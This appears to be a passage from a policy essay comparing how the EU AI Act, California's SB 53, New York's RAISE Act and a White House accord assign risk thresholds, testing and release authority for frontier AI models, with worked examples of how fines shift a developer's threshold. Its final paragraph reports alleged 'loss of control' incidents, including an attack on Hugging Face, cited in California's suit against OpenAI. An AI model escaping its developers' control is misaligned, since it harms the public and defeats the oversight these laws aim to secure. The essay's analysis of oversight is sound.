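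An overseer might also reduce differences between auditors by setting a common evidence threshold. Without one, random assignment prevents a developer from choosing the 10% auditor but makes the verdict depend partly on luck. In the example, all five auditors agreed about the evidence, but the model's release would depend on which one was assigned.

### The EU's rules

The EU AI Act is the strongest current law on this. It places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations poses this risk. Developers of these models must test them, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. The duties took effect in August 2025, and the Act gave the European Commission power to enforce them from August 2026.

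The Commission can test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. This power is most useful when the model runs on the developer's own computers, because copies of published weights will remain in use whatever the Commission orders. The Act does not require the Commission's approval before release, so a dangerous model could reach the public before officials examine it.

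A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers one way to show that they comply. Developers who follow its safety chapter decide in advance how much risk they will accept, add a safety margin for uncertainty, and go ahead only if they judge the risk acceptable. They must also use independent outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough or they cannot find anyone qualified. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code, while Meta refused.

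The Code puts the burden of proof on the developer, because a model that is neither clearly safe nor clearly dangerous would not pass. That is stricter than a policy that requires safeguards only when tests "demonstrate" danger. But the developer proposes both the acceptable risk and the size of the margin. The firm in the earlier example could set a threshold of 10%, lower it to 8% as a margin, and release a model with a 5% chance of being dangerous. The Commission could challenge this as inadequate, but it would have no official figure to cite.

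### State laws and the White House accord

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its main duties on developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and build the largest models. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and disclose how much outside evaluators took part in their assessments. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state. The law does not require an outside audit or give any official the power to approve a release in advance.

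SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The definition sets a minimum size for the harm but not a minimum likelihood. One developer could reasonably treat a 5% chance as material, and another could require 20%. The state would have trouble proving either wrong if each had followed its own published framework.

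The law also protects certain employees who report serious dangers to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities or to people inside the company with the authority to investigate. This list does not include private evaluators such as METR and Apollo. An engineer who reported a danger to an embedded evaluator could therefore have less legal protection than one who reported it to the attorney general. If governments plan to rely on embedded evaluation, they should extend the protection to conversations with approved evaluators.

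New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027. The version legislators passed earlier that year would have prohibited developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Someone, eventually perhaps a court, would have had to decide which risks were unreasonable. The final version dropped this prohibition and follows California's approach more closely, although it gives developers only 72 hours to report a serious incident.

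Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI have also signed a voluntary White House accord, pledging to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. The accord lets each company choose its evaluators, and it applied to OpenAI's narrow agreements as well as Anthropic's broader one. Because such different arrangements can satisfy the pledge, it gives the public little assurance about any particular one.

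| | Who sets the threshold | Who tests the model | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | The developer, subject to challenge by the Commission | The developer, usually with outside evaluators; the Commission may also test | The developer beforehand; the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |
| California's SB 53 | The developer | The developer, which must disclose any outside role | The developer; the state can seek fines afterwards |
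| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | The developer | The developer | The developer; the state can seek fines afterwards |
| White House accord | The developer | The developer, with outside evaluators it chooses | The developer |

None of these measures specifies how much weight to give a missed danger relative to a false alarm, or sets a standard of evidence that would imply that weight. In drug regulation, by contrast, the FDA decides whether the evidence is good enough before a company may sell a drug.

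### Whether penalties can move the threshold

A law can indirectly make a miss more expensive for the firm. The firm in the earlier example loses 1 unit from a false alarm and 9 from a miss, so its threshold is 10%. If a unit is worth $100 million, the maximum penalty under SB 53, which is $1 million per violation, would add only 0.01 units to the cost of a miss and leave the threshold at almost exactly 10%. Even for the smallest company subject to the law's main duties, $1 million is less than a day's revenue.

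The EU can fine these developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. For this firm the maximum would be $600 million, or 6 units, which would lower its threshold to 1/(1 + 15), or about 6%. The firm would still release the model with a 5% chance of being dangerous. Both calculations assume that a fine follows every miss, but the laws punish breaches of duty, so a developer that obeyed the rules and was wrong might pay nothing.

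Two California bills proposed giving outsiders a larger role. SB 813, which State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, would have the state designate private bodies to certify AI models. A developer sued over harm caused by a certified model could use the certification in its defence. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with the state and create a way to report auditors' misconduct, which is part of the role *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes for an overseer.

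The legal defence in SB 813 could have the unintended effect of raising the firm's own threshold. If lawsuits make up 5 of the 9 units that the firm would lose from a miss, a certificate that reliably protected it from them would reduce its loss to 4 and raise its threshold from 10% to 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. This would be harmless if the certifying body applied society's threshold and ran tests that the firm could not weaken. But if developers could choose among competing certifiers, the bill might protect them from liability without making the judgment any stricter.

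Lawsuits can also expose how a company reached its decisions. California sued OpenAI in November. According to ITPro, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the attack on Hugging Face one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control" and accused the company of putting growth and speed ahead of safety. The state has yet to prove these allegations. If the case proceeds far enough, it could bring out internal records, as lawsuits over Vioxx and glyphosate did.
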